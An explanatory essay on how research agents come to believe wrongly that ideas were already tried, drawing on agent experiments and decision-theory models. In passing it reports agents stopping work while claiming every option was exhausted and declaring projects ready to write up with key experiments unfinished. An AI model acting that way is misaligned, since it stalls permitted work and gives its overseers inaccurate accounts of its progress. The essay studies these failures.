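# False beliefs about prior art as a barrier to exploration in automated research agents

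## What counts as a false belief about prior art, and how a research agent comes to hold one

In patent law, prior art is what people already knew when someone claimed an invention. In research it covers everything already published, tried or known that bears on whether an idea is new or worth trying, including a researcher's own earlier experiments. A false belief about prior art is a mistake about this record. A researcher may drop a good idea because she wrongly thinks that someone has published it, that someone has tested it and failed, or that everyone who tried it has failed. Or she may spend a year rediscovering an old idea that she thinks is new.

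Both mistakes also occur in research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments or attempt proofs, and decide what to do next with little human direction. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, require only that the system, rather than a person, select the next action in at least one stage of research. When an agent making that selection wrongly believes an idea is old, it stops considering the idea, usually without anyone noticing. This reduces exploration, which means spending effort on options of uncertain value, partly to learn about them.

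Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a good example, in which two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked for two weeks on a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few training steps as possible. The agents could change the optimizer, which is the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments of its weights, and a few settings such as the learning rate, which scales those adjustments. In the first wave of runs, they tried Shampoo and SOAP, two related optimizers from the literature, and abandoned them. They had tuned settings specific to these optimizers without first retuning the learning rate. An optimizer can look worthless at a learning rate that suited a different one, so this was weak evidence against SOAP. In the last wave, both agents' best recipes applied SOAP to part of the network and reached the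 target in 2,930 and 2,950 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

SOAP's return in later recipes does not prove that the early verdict was wrong. Those recipes combined it with another optimizer, and by then the agents could also read what human contestants had posted. Prime Intellect only doubts that every abandoned direction deserved to be abandoned. Still, the first wave had shown only that SOAP did not help at that learning rate, and the agents moved on as if they had shown that it did not help in general.

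### Three beliefs behind "it has been tried"

Someone who says that an idea "has been tried" may mean that it has already been published and works. This belief stops an agent whose reward depends on novelty, since repeating a paper earns it no reward. An agent rewarded only for better results can still copy the idea, and has more reason to try it if it believes the idea has worked before.

Prime Intellect ran agents both with and without a novelty requirement. In one wave, according to the README of the *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, every idea had to pass a check that it was more than a known method or an adjusted setting. In the other waves, the agents were free to borrow and did so heavily. Claude Code's record recipe, for example, includes an optimizer change that a human contestant had posted publicly. The agents set records in these waves but never improved on the baseline in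 the novelty wave. The comparison is uneven, however, because the novelty wave had only 335 of the archive's 10,428 runs. An agent that is free to copy may also falsely assume that a published improvement is already part of the recipe it started from, and so never try it.

The speaker may instead mean that somebody tested the idea and it failed. For any agent, whatever its reward, that lowers the chance that the idea works. How much it should lower that chance depends on the test. A false negative result is an experiment that fails although the idea works, because of a bug, noise or unsuitable settings, which are all common in research code. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a follow-up from August 2026 with 18 models, concludes that a negative result in this contest is evidence only about the specific recipe tested. Yet the weaker models dropped whole families of ideas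 after a single run and took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad.

Another such belief is that a problem must be hopeless because many able people have attempted it, and an agent can come to hold it without any failed test. Chemistry World's *An opportunity ignored* retells the joke about an economist who walks past a $100 bill on the pavement, reasoning that if it were real, someone would already have picked it up. On a busy street with sharp-eyed passers-by, that inference is usually right. It is wrong when the others never looked, or looked with weaker tools than the newcomer has. Research agents naturally face this situation with open problems, which are questions that specialists have posed and that have no published answer. Some models stop work when they recognise one.

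The three beliefs also differ in how hard they are to correct. An agent can refute "it is published" by opening the paper in question and finding that it reports something else. To refute "it failed", the agent has to read how the earlier test worked and often has to run a better one. "Everyone has tried" refers to no particular document or experiment, so the agent can check it only by making the attempt. Whether a check is worth the effort depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding without it.

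### The agent's work cycle

Most research agents repeat some version of five steps. One idea from the speedrun's novelty wave can illustrate them. The idea is recorded in *autoresearch novelty bench*, a dataset of runs from that experiment.

1. The agent proposes an idea. Here Claude Code proposed replacing a fixed setting in Muon, the contest's reference optimizer, with one that adapts to the state of training.
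2. It compares the idea with earlier work and passes or rejects it. This step is the novelty check. The agent's note on the Muon idea gives its status as still awaiting an "existence-check".
3. It tests the idea. One training run ended at a loss of 3.327, short of the target of 3.28 (lower is better).
4. It records the outcome. The idea got one row in a table, with the verdict "inconclusive".
5. It chooses again, with the record in front of it.

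An agent depends on its written record more than a person depends on a notebook, because a language model can only process a limited amount of text at once. Over several days, it has to rely on files to remember earlier work. Prime Intellect had its agents keep a running log so that a new instance could continue where the last one stopped, but any information left out of the log is lost.

The share of systems with an explicit novelty check depends on which systems one counts. Ding and colleagues found that only 9 of 24 systems reported any method for verifying novelty, though two coders agreed on that item only 60% of the time. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, write that pipelines that generate ideas almost always include a novelty check. The two findings are compatible because the 24 systems include some that only run experiments or review papers.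 Some checks reject an idea or send it back for rewriting, while others produce a score that a later step may ignore. Mistakenly judging an idea to be already published eliminates it if the check is a strict filter, but may be harmless if the check is only advisory.

### Four places where a false belief can enter

A language model can judge an idea to be old from its training alone, before any search. It may do so without a specific reference, so it can mistake a new idea for a famous old one that resembles it. Its memory also lacks papers published after its training cutoff. In the August experiment, Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet, so memory was their only source of literature. The company had tried a few runs with a tool for searching papers and found the models slightly more creative without it. This is only a loose impression, but it fits the worry that easy access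 to the literature discourages agents from trying ideas.

An agent can also mistake an established technique for a new one. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes Claude Code repeatedly treating cosine learning-rate schedules as a creative breakthrough across runs. These schedules lower the learning rate along a smooth curve and have been standard practice for years. The technique is so common that the model probably knew about it. It seems that a model can know a technique well and still fail to recognise it as old when it comes up as an idea.

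The usual remedy is a literature search with a judge, but this can also give the agent false beliefs. In the typical design that Liu and colleagues describe, the system searches a database of papers and a language model judges whether any result is too close to the proposal. The search may return the wrong papers. The judge may mistake a shared topic for a shared idea, or reject a whole proposal because one part is old, although most good papers are not new in every part. To test whether a check recognises prior work, Liu and colleagues reword a published paper as a new-looking proposal and run the check twice, first with the original in the reference pool and then without it. A check that recognises the copy should reject the proposal only in the first run, so a rejection in both runs must have some other cause.

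Designers can also deliberately bias the judge toward finding that an idea is already known. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a literature agent that assumes the central claim is already known and then looks for evidence of this. It grades each claim on a scale from OPEN to KNOWN. If the grade is KNOWN, the system must either reformulate its contribution or show that the old result does not cover the new one. The second option is a safeguard because it lets the system defend an idea that was wrongly graded KNOWN.

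Searches that end too soon produce the opposite error. *SciExplore* (2026) reports agents that took the lack of an immediate match as proof that something did not exist. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe the "101st-paper trap", in which the idea that comes naturally after reading a hundred papers in a field may be the content of the hundred-and-first. To avoid it, their system, which runs many research projects in parallel, reads roughly 400 to 2,000 papers per topic.

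An agent can also pick up false beliefs from a third place, the log of past runs. Logs are compressed, so they can easily keep a verdict but lose the conditions behind it. *autoresearch novelty bench* records the verdict "neutral" for the first run of one altered version of Muon and "improved" for the second, which used the same script with a different random seed. It also records "improved" for unmodified Muon, presumably because the result was compared with the contest's official figure and not a fresh run. An agent that reads only the verdict column will believe different things depending on which row it reads.

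Relying on logs can lead an agent to overlook work as well as to wrongly discredit it. In Sun and colleagues' deployments, finished evaluations sometimes never reached the summary table, and the planning agent assumed they had not been run because it read the table and not the disk. Prime Intellect found a similar error when Claude reported that Codex had never repeated its novelty-wave experiments with several seeds. Codex had repeated them, but Claude's search did not match the file names.

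Messages from other agents are the last of the four. In the first speedrun wave, each agent wrote the other a handoff note of promising directions. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, go much further with Station, an environment in which about six agents publish papers to one another and build on what they read. An agent there can inherit a colleague's mistaken "this does not work" just as a human reader can. In a case described by Sun and colleagues, a reviewing agent read only the abstract of a paper and wrongly declared that the paper conflicted with a proposed idea. The agent refining the idea did not check this claim and changed the idea to avoid the supposed overlap. After several rounds of this, the proposal had shrunk to a safe and uninteresting benchmark. Sun and colleagues grade this failure by severity and visibility, not by frequency,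 so their catalogue shows that it happens but not how often.

Once an agent holds a false belief, the belief tends to spread. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examines six systems that search the web and write reports, and attributes part of their failures to invented claims that spread to later steps. Ding and colleagues see the same thing between agents, when one agent's output becomes another's premise without being checked. Extra agents do not help much if they all run on the same model or read the same record, because they are then prone to shared error, where many agents make the same mistake. Station mixes models from three companies, which should reduce the risk. But it also makes every agent pause at intervals to reassess the novelty and importance of its work, and GPT-5.5 writes all of those reassessments. Du and Chung intended this as an independent second look, though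 it also means that a gap in GPT-5.5's memory can mislead every agent at once.

### Belief against fact

Setting what the agent believes against what is true gives four cases.

| | In fact new, or never competently tested | In fact published, or competently tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent believes it was tried** | False "tried" belief. In a novelty check: a false alarm. The agent drops an idea that deserved a trial. | Correct. The agent saves the effort, or copies the result. |
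| **Agent believes it is new** | Correct. The trial goes ahead. | In a novelty check: a miss. The agent repeats old work and may present it as a discovery. |

"False alarm" and "miss" apply only to the novelty check. A false alarm occurs when the check rejects a new idea, and Liu and colleagues measure false alarms mainly on ideas that human researchers later published. A miss occurs when the check accepts an idea that was already published. A false "tried" belief is a broader concept that also covers an agent that trusts a botched experiment, or that gives up on a problem because it wrongly assumes that serious people have worked on it and failed.

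Misses are easier to see than false alarms. A miss produces a paper or a result that any specialist can check against the literature, while a false alarm leaves at most a line in a log. This may be part of the reason designers worry more about misses. *pAI/MSc* counts the confident production of already established work among the most common failures of automated research. This failure may well be common, but it also embarrasses people in public, which makes it more likely to be reported than an experiment that an agent never ran.

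### What "belief" means here

An agent's belief, as we use the term, is a state that shows in what the agent says and does. An agent that believes an idea is already known might write that it is known, grade it KNOWN, or leave it out of the next batch of experiments. We can describe beliefs this way without deciding whether the agent has experiences or convictions in the human sense.

However, what an agent says doesn't always match what it does. Late in the first speedrun wave, Claude Code wrote "every marginal lever exhausted" and ended its loop, then resumed work two minutes later. A couple of hours after that, it again declared itself exhausted and sat idle until a person told it to continue. It may have wrongly concluded that everything worth trying had been tried. Prime Intellect instead classifies the episode as reluctance to work without supervision, in which case "exhausted" is just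 what the model writes when it stops. Sun and colleagues similarly report that, after a few failures, their agents declared a project ready to write up while its key experiments were unfinished.

Correcting an agent's false belief about prior art shows whether that belief was keeping it from pursuing an idea. If the agent returns to the idea after learning that nobody has properly tested it, the false belief was the obstacle. If it still doesn't pursue the idea, the cause is something else, and better information about prior art will not fix it.

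## Theory of one decision: when should the belief that an idea was tried stop a trial?

A researcher who suspects that someone has already tried her idea can run the trial anyway, drop the idea, or check first. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) shows how to calculate the value of information, using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract. The lowest bid wins, and the company wants to know how much it should pay to learn the lowest competing bid in advance. If it knew, it could bid just under its rival, or stay out if the rival's price was below its own costs. The information is worth the resulting increase in the company's expected profit.

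Information is therefore worth nothing if no possible answer would change the decision. Free information never has negative value for someone who reasons correctly, since she can always ignore it.

### A worked example

Suppose an idea works with probability p = 0.10. A trial uses resources worth c, and a success is worth 20c. The trial detects a working idea with probability s = 0.8 and never gives a false positive. It therefore succeeds 8% of the time and returns 1.6c on average, for a net value of 0.6c. The trial would break even at p = 0.0625.

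A success rate of one in ten is realistic for some fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a finding that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials fail to reach approval.

Now suppose a competent researcher has already run this trial and it failed. Out of 1,000 such ideas, 100 work, and the trial detects 80 of them. That leaves 920 failed trials, 20 of which tested ideas that work. The chance that the idea works has therefore fallen to p(1 − s)/(1 − ps) = 20/920, or about 0.022. A second trial is then worth about −0.65c, so the researcher should drop the idea.

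*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for an agent that searches a company's records for a missing specification. Each failed search makes it less likely that the specification is there, and so less likely that the next search will find it. The model assumes that the agent knows or can estimate the chance that the records contain the specification and the chance that one search would find it. A research agent often has only a rough idea of the equivalent numbers.

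Usually the researcher is also unsure whether the earlier failure happened. The trial is worth 0.6c if nobody has tried the idea and −0.65c if somebody competent has tried and failed. Its expected value is zero when her credence in the earlier failure is about 0.48. Above that, she should drop the idea unless she can check whether the failure happened.

This threshold depends heavily on how much success is worth. Below 12.5c, the idea would not be worth trying even if it were new. Above 57.5c, it would be worth trying again after one competent attempt had failed. A belief in one earlier failure affects the decision only between those values, so it is a poor reason to give up on a very valuable idea that takes few resources to test.

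An agent rewarded only for novelty should stop at a lower credence when the concern is that someone has already published the idea. It would lose the whole cost c on a repeat, so it should stop once its credence that the idea has been published reaches 0.375.

### What a literature check is worth

Suppose the researcher can run a literature check that always reveals whether a competent trial has failed. If her credence in an earlier failure is 0.6, then without the check she would drop the idea and gain nothing. With the check, she has a 40% chance of learning that nobody has tried the idea, and she then runs a trial worth 0.6c. The check is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.6c = 0.24c. If her credence is 0.98, that chance is only 2%, and the check is worth 0.012c.

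Real checks are sometimes wrong, so the last column of the table gives the value of a check that is wrong one time in five, whether or not an earlier failure exists.

| Credence in an earlier failure | Trial without checking | Perfect check | Check that is wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35c | 0.13c | 0.01c |
| 0.48 | about 0 | 0.31c | 0.19c |
| 0.60 | −0.15c | 0.24c | 0.11c |
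| 0.90 | −0.53c | 0.06c | 0 |
| 0.98 | −0.63c | 0.012c | 0 |

Checking is most valuable when the researcher is indifferent between trying the idea and dropping it. If her credence that the idea has been tried is above about 0.79, the imperfect check has no value, because she would drop the idea even after a report that nobody has tried it.

An overconfident false belief therefore makes the agent drop a good idea and removes its reason to check. Suppose a perfect check reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05c and the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 that the idea was tried. An agent with this credence runs the check and gains 0.19c on average. An agent that is 98% sure skips the check, which is the right choice given what it believes.

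There is some evidence that confidence discourages people from checking. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians received more and more information about one patient. Their confidence in their diagnosis rose substantially, while their accuracy improved only modestly. The paper also cites recent work in which highly confident physicians made more errors and spent less time considering rarer conditions.

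Language models often search in response to a question's wording instead of a gap in their knowledge. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on questions about news that was probably too recent for their training data. When a question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web 98–99% of the time. Without such a cue, they searched 82% and 77% of the time, respectively. This is worrying for research agents, because a proposed idea rarely comes with a date that would prompt a search. Mistral Small didn't search on 152 of the news questions, and it answered 90 of these with "not enough information", so it may have noticed that it didn't know and still not searched. However, the models tested are small or old by late 2026 standards, and they were answering multiple-choice questions,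 not judging research ideas.

Conflicting evidence should also prompt more searching. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), models searched an artificial internet that sometimes contained a planted false source. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false source and 6.61 with it. When the false source was present, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but they stayed confident.

Telling models to search more would not completely fix the problem. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) documents searches that cannot help, for example on questions to which nobody knows the answer. These searches cost money and can lead a model to attempt a question it would otherwise have correctly declined to answer.

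### Inference from silence

Often the researcher finds no report of anyone trying the idea, and reasons that if it worked, someone would have published it. The strength of this argument depends on the chance t that someone competent tried the idea and the chance r that they would have reported a success.

If the idea works, a success is published with probability tsr, because someone has to try the idea, find that it works, and report it. If the idea doesn't work, no success is ever published. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the idea works, given that no success has been published, is p(1 − tsr)/(1 − ptsr).

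Suppose r = 0.9. If someone has very probably tried the idea (t = 0.9), silence lowers the chance that it works to about 0.038, and the trial is worth −0.40c. If t = 0.1, silence lowers the chance only to about 0.093, and the trial is worth 0.50c. The break-even chance is 0.0625, so the same silence justifies skipping the trial in the first case and running it in the second.

The lack of a published success should stop this trial only if tsr exceeds 0.4, meaning that a working idea would have had more than a 40% chance of being published by now. Since s is 0.8, tr must exceed 0.5. If fewer than half of successes are ever reported, the lack of a published one is not enough to stop the trial, even if someone has certainly tried the idea.

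Many possible earlier attempts can together count against a trial, even if each is unlikely. If seven people each had an independent 10% chance of having tried the idea, the lack of a report from any of them is just enough to push the idea below break-even.

*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) examines the same argument, building on philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of when someone can reliably think "if that were true I would have heard about it by now". Goldberg requires a source that covers the subject reliably, has had enough time to report, and has stayed silent. He also requires that a report would have reached the person.

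The formula above assumes receptivity, meaning that the researcher would have come across every relevant report. If the researcher would have come across only half of them, then with t = 0.9 the chance that the idea works is about 0.070 instead of 0.038, and the trial is worth 0.12c instead of −0.40c. An agent with an old training cutoff or a poor search tool is in this position, so it should treat its failure to find a paper as weaker evidence, both that nobody has succeeded and that the idea is new.

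The formula also assumes that nobody publishes failures. If researchers reported failures as reliably as successes, finding no published result would suggest only that nobody had tried the idea, and the chance that it works would stay at 0.10. Finding no result lowers that chance only to the extent that failures go unpublished more often than successes.

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* models two firms that can each pursue two lines of research, one of them risky. Each firm benefits when its competitor works in the wrong direction, so neither reveals its dead ends. This secrecy leads firms to repeat each other's failures and to abandon the risky line too early, which are the two mistakes a research agent can make about prior art.

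### The banknote on the pavement

The economist who walks past a banknote is making an inference from silence, where the silence is that the note is still there. Anyone who bends down can tell whether it is real, and will pocket it if it is, so s and r are both close to 1. The argument then depends on t, the chance that somebody has already bent down to look.

Slate Star Codex's *Money On The Ground* (2014) defends the economist on this basis. Someone could easily be the first to notice a just-dropped $20 bill, but a bill that seems to have been lying in Times Square all week is more likely to be a picture painted on the pavement. Suppose half of all objects that look like banknotes are real. If there is a 10% chance that someone has already examined this one, the probability that it is real is 0.47. If that chance is 99%, the probability falls to about 0.01.

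Even then, the economist should bend down. If the effort is worth ten cents and the note would be worth $20, bending down is worthwhile when the probability that the note is real exceeds 0.005. The economist wrongly assumes that a note that is probably not real isn't worth checking.

Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Gross, Me, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2010) describes two real cases. At Davos, Daniel Gross picked up a piece of paper from the floor and found it was a real £10 note. The post's author saw what looked like folded money near Wall Street, remembered the joke, picked it up anyway and found an advertisement. Both were right to look, because looking took so little effort. Gross concluded that the efficient market hypothesis, which implies that easy profits should already be gone, must be false. That goes too far, since the hypothesis can be a good guide even if people occasionally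 find real money.

Research ideas usually take more work to test than a banknote does, so the estimate of t matters more, and it is easy to get wrong. One commenter on the Slate Star Codex post recalls thinking at school of using electrical forces to create sensations of touch. The commenter dropped the idea, assuming that "the real scientists and engineers" were already working on it, and found much later that hardly anyone was interested. This is one person's recollection, but it is a good example of someone falsely believing an idea was tried without having seen a failed experiment or a paper.

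Another commenter asks how long a $20 bill would stay on the ground at a back-injury clinic. Passers-by may leave it there because bending down hurts, not because the bill is fake. Likewise, if an experiment would have taken a specialist a month but takes an agent an afternoon, the specialist's decision not to run it is weak evidence about whether the agent should. People can also hide their successes. A commenter at a sports betting company reports that the partners make plenty of money in this way and don't want to attract competitors, so r is low in that business.

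Chemistry World describes colleagues in large organisations making the argument by asking, "If this is such a good idea, why isn't someone else doing it already?" The column criticises this as a demand for proof of a negative. Under the formula, the proposer has to show less. In the worked example, it is enough to show that the chance that someone tried the idea and would have reported a success is below one half.

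### When the assumptions fail

The worked example assumes that the earlier trial was as good as the new one. If the earlier trial had only a 20% chance of detecting a working idea, its failure lowers p from 0.10 to 0.082, and a proper trial is still worth 0.31c. The speedrun agents first tested SOAP without retuning the learning rate, so those tests may have been this weak. Researchers could use agents' run records to estimate how often the agents' own tests miss working ideas.

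Repeated failures are stronger evidence against an idea than a single failure, but only if they are independent. In the example, three independent failures of the weak test would be enough to stop the trial. If all three tests used the same faulty code, their failures would be little more evidence than one. Shared error therefore matters even in a single decision, because an agent that counts five copies of the same mistake as five failures will give up too soon.

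The example also assumes that tools have not changed. Suppose that half of the ideas that work with today's tools would have failed with the tools of the earlier trial. That trial would then have detected only 40% of the ideas that work now, and the new trial would exactly break even. If more than half would have failed, one earlier failure is not enough reason to stop the new trial.

Failures on different ideas can also be connected, because each one is evidence of how hard the problem is. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who spends resources to think up new approaches and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and even a valid one takes time to succeed. If the difficulty of the problem is known, the best strategy is to work on each approach for a set time, then drop it for good.

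When a problem's difficulty is unknown, it can be worth returning to an approach that was set aside. If a second approach also fails, that suggests the problem is hard, so the first may have failed because it needed more time. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the solver believes that the first approach is valid with probability 0.41 after setting it aside. This rises to 0.43 after an equal effort on the second approach fails. The first approach has not become more promising overall, because success on a hard problem also takes longer. But inventing a third approach has become less attractive too, so the solver returns to the first two before trying to invent another.

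Wu's model bears on the belief that a problem has defeated everyone. If even a hard problem can be solved, the solver in the model never permanently stops generating new approaches, however many have failed, but if "hard" means impossible, the solver stops after a limited number. The model often overstates the value of persistence, because it assumes that the only downside of effort is delay. Still, it shows that a long list of failures can be a reason to go back to an old approach.

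### The case for caution

When the belief is true, dropping the idea is the right decision and saves money. Suppose an agent believes that 100 ideas have each failed a competent test, and it is right about 80 of them. If it drops all 100, it avoids losses of about 52c on the 80 and gives up gains of 12c on the other 20, so dropping them all is better than trying them all. Checking each idea first would be better still if a reliable check cost less than 0.12c per idea.

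Repeating other people's failures is also a problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* points out that when someone abandons a project without publishing, the next person to try it may never learn that they repeated it. It cites an estimate by Chalmers and Glasziou that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted, partly because researchers don't take account of earlier evidence. Repeated failures can make up only part of that waste.

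Some agents already persist too long. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents had the tools to abandon their projects and start again, but neither did, although their own reviews kept returning negative verdicts. After its early attempts to build a detector failed, one agent argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The experiment's requirement that each agent produce a paper may partly explain this behavior. Still, the example is a reason not to treat more persistence as the cure for false "tried" beliefs, since this agent stayed with its project and still concluded from its own failures that the goal was impossible.

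Being suspicious of a competitor's silence can also prevent bad investments. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2022), in *Negative results in science*, model two players who each receive private evidence about the same risky project and compete to invest first. Each worries that the other has stayed out because of bad news, so both wait for stronger evidence before they invest. A planner who mainly wants to avoid unprofitable projects may prefer this delay to having the players share their results.

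## Theory of repeated and shared search: why the mistake can last

A researcher who wrongly drops an idea often doesn't return to it, because she learns least about the ideas she has stopped working on. If she wrongly believes that an idea is untried and promising, she works on it and changes her mind when the trials fail, but if she wrongly believes that it has already failed, she never runs the trial that would correct her.

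However, working on an idea doesn't correct mistakes about who had it first, because it shows only whether the idea works. Someone who unknowingly repeats a published success gets a good result and may think it is new until a reader points to the earlier paper.

### An optimal searcher can be wrong for ever

Economists study this problem with the two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options whose payoffs the chooser does not fully know. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies it to a seller choosing between two prices, and finds that even a seller who follows the best possible policy can settle on the worse price for ever, without learning that the other is better.

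*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) presents a later model that makes it easy to see why. One option is safe and pays a known amount s per period. The other is risky. If it is good, it pays lump sums at random times, averaging g per period, where g is greater than s. If it is bad, it never pays. The first lump sum proves that the risky option is good. Until it arrives, the searcher grows more pessimistic each period.

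Let λ be the rate at which a good option produces lump sums, r the rate at which the searcher discounts the future, and μ = r/λ. A single searcher should give up when her belief that the risky option is good falls to

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs).

Suppose s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 0.5, so that p* = 0.25. A searcher who starts with a belief of 0.5 and receives no payoff eventually reaches this cut-off and stops. A good option has a one in three chance of producing no payoff by then, so she abandons a third of all good options. Using the safe option gives her no information about the risky one, so her belief stays at 0.25 and she never goes back.

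Her decision to stop is reasonable, because continuing would waste more on bad options than she would gain from the good ones it rescued. If she were five times as patient (μ = 0.1), she would continue until her belief fell to 1/12 and would abandon only one good option in 11.

With the same numbers, the two kinds of false belief lead to different losses. Suppose the evidence supports a starting belief of 0.5, but one searcher starts at 0.8 because she has overlooked earlier failures. If the option is bad, she spends about 2.5 units of effort on it before giving up, where one unit is the average time a good option takes to succeed. With the right starting belief, she would have spent 1.1 units, so her mistake wastes 1.4 units and ends when she gives up. Another searcher starts at 0.2 because she wrongly believes that a competent test has failed. This is below the cut-off, so she never tries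 the option, and she misses every good option about which she makes this mistake.

### The hot stove effect

The searcher in this model either works on an option or ignores it. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a more general bias called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids cold ones too. Learners repeat what has gone well, so they return to options they overrate and correct the mistake. They avoid options they underrate, so they tend to keep underrating them. The bias works against risky and novel options in particular, because these are the most likely to look bad at first by chance.

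The bias can appear even when learners try an option less often after bad results, without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoff averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if her average is positive and only once more if it isn't. Ten new results dilute a first average of +1 to an expected value of about 0.17, while a single new result moves a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. Over many learners, the final average is −0.14, and 59% end up below zero.

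Perfect Bayesian reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners' beliefs about an option are right on average, but if they sample it more after good results, most of them still end up underestimating it. The high estimates of a minority offset these underestimates.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for experiments in general. If a clinical trial assigns more patients to treatments that look promising early on, the average observed effect of each treatment understates its true effect. A research agent that gives promising changes several random seeds and poor ones a single run collects data in the same way, so its log will be too negative on average, even if every entry is accurate. The bias disappears as an idea gets more runs, but it remains for ideas the agent has abandoned.

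Denrell and March find that learners explore more when they adapt slowly, imprecisely, or with an unreliable memory. An agent with a complete log of its failures may therefore give up on good ideas more readily than a forgetful one. But forgetting also makes learners persist with poor options. Rerunning failures more often than successes would overcorrect, because Denrell's theorem implies that a learner who samples more after bad results tends to overestimate an option's value.

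### When other failures revive an old approach

In Rothschild's problem, a searcher may never return to an option she has abandoned, because she learns nothing about it from her other work. This assumption doesn't hold in Wu's model, where the difficulty of the problem is unknown and each failure is also evidence about every other approach.

Under the optimal policy, the solver always works on the approaches that have received the least effort so far, and invents a new one once all of them have reached a threshold, which rises with the number of approaches. In one of Wu's examples, three-quarters of approaches are valid, and a valid one succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. The solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and 1.06 on the second, then works on both for another 0.13 units before inventing a third. This return to the first approach is short, at about 6% of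 the time spent by then.

Wu also explains why the solver keeps inventing approaches when even hard problems are solvable. After enough failures, the solver concludes that all her approaches so far were flawed. A flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so those failures are little evidence of its difficulty. Her estimate of the difficulty gradually returns to its initial value, at which inventing a new approach was worthwhile.

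Wu doesn't consider a solver with a false record, but the rule suggests how one would behave. Suppose the solver in the example wrongly believes that somebody has already spent 1.1 units on the first approach. She starts with the second, brings it up to 1.1, and then works on both, so the mistake only delays the first approach. But the threshold never rises above the level that would be right for a problem known to be hard. If she credits the first approach with more effort than that, she will always prefer to invent something new, so the belief that experts have worked on an approach for decades can exclude it permanently.

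### Cascades of rejection

Other people's work could supply the missing information about an abandoned idea, but only if they reveal enough of what they know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has some private evidence and sees what the earlier people decided, but not their evidence. An informational cascade begins when it is rational for someone to ignore her own evidence and follow the others.

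Suppose an idea is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's private evidence is right 70% of the time. People adopt the idea if they think it is probably good, and toss a coin if they are undecided. The idea is in fact good, but the first two people get misleading evidence. The last two columns give each person's belief that the idea is good.

| Person | Private evidence | Decision | Belief, seeing only decisions | Belief, seeing all evidence so far |
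|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | bad | rejects | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bob | bad | rejects | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Carol | good | rejects | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Dan | good | rejects | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Eve | good | rejects | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Carol's evidence is good, but it does not outweigh two rejections. She would have rejected the idea whatever her evidence was, so Dan learns nothing from her decision and faces the same choice she did. If five more people follow with good evidence, they will all reject it too, although the ten pieces of evidence together make the idea 99% likely to be good.

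The 1992 paper gives a formula for the long-run chance of a wrong cascade. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the group permanently rejects a good idea in 25% of cases. Even at 90%, it does so in 6% of cases. If everyone could see everyone else's evidence, the group would eventually judge the idea correctly.

In research, a wrong cascade of rejection should be harder to escape than a wrong cascade of adoption. When people adopt a bad idea, their experiments fail and colleagues may hear about it, but rejecting a good idea produces no results that could expose the mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a case with the same structure, in which patients on a transplant list refuse good kidneys because earlier patients refused them.

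Cascades are also easy to break. In the example, one public piece of favorable evidence, no more accurate than anyone's private evidence, would raise Carol's belief to 0.64, and she would adopt the idea. Later agents are in the same position as Carol and Dan if a shared log records only "abandoned", but they can judge the evidence themselves if the log includes the learning rate and the training curve.

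### Waiting for someone else to try

Searchers may explore too little even if they see all of each other's results. Everyone who sees a result benefits from it, but only the searcher who runs the experiment spends the time and resources, so each would prefer that someone else run it.

Keller and colleagues study this with several searchers who face the same risky option and observe one another's actions and results. If N searchers cooperate, they should replace μ + 1 in the formula for the cut-off with μ + N. With the numbers used above, ten cooperating searchers continue until their belief falls to 1/22 and abandon only one good option in 21. If each looks after her own interests, then in the symmetric equilibrium they all stop at 0.25, as a single searcher would, and abandon a third of good options.

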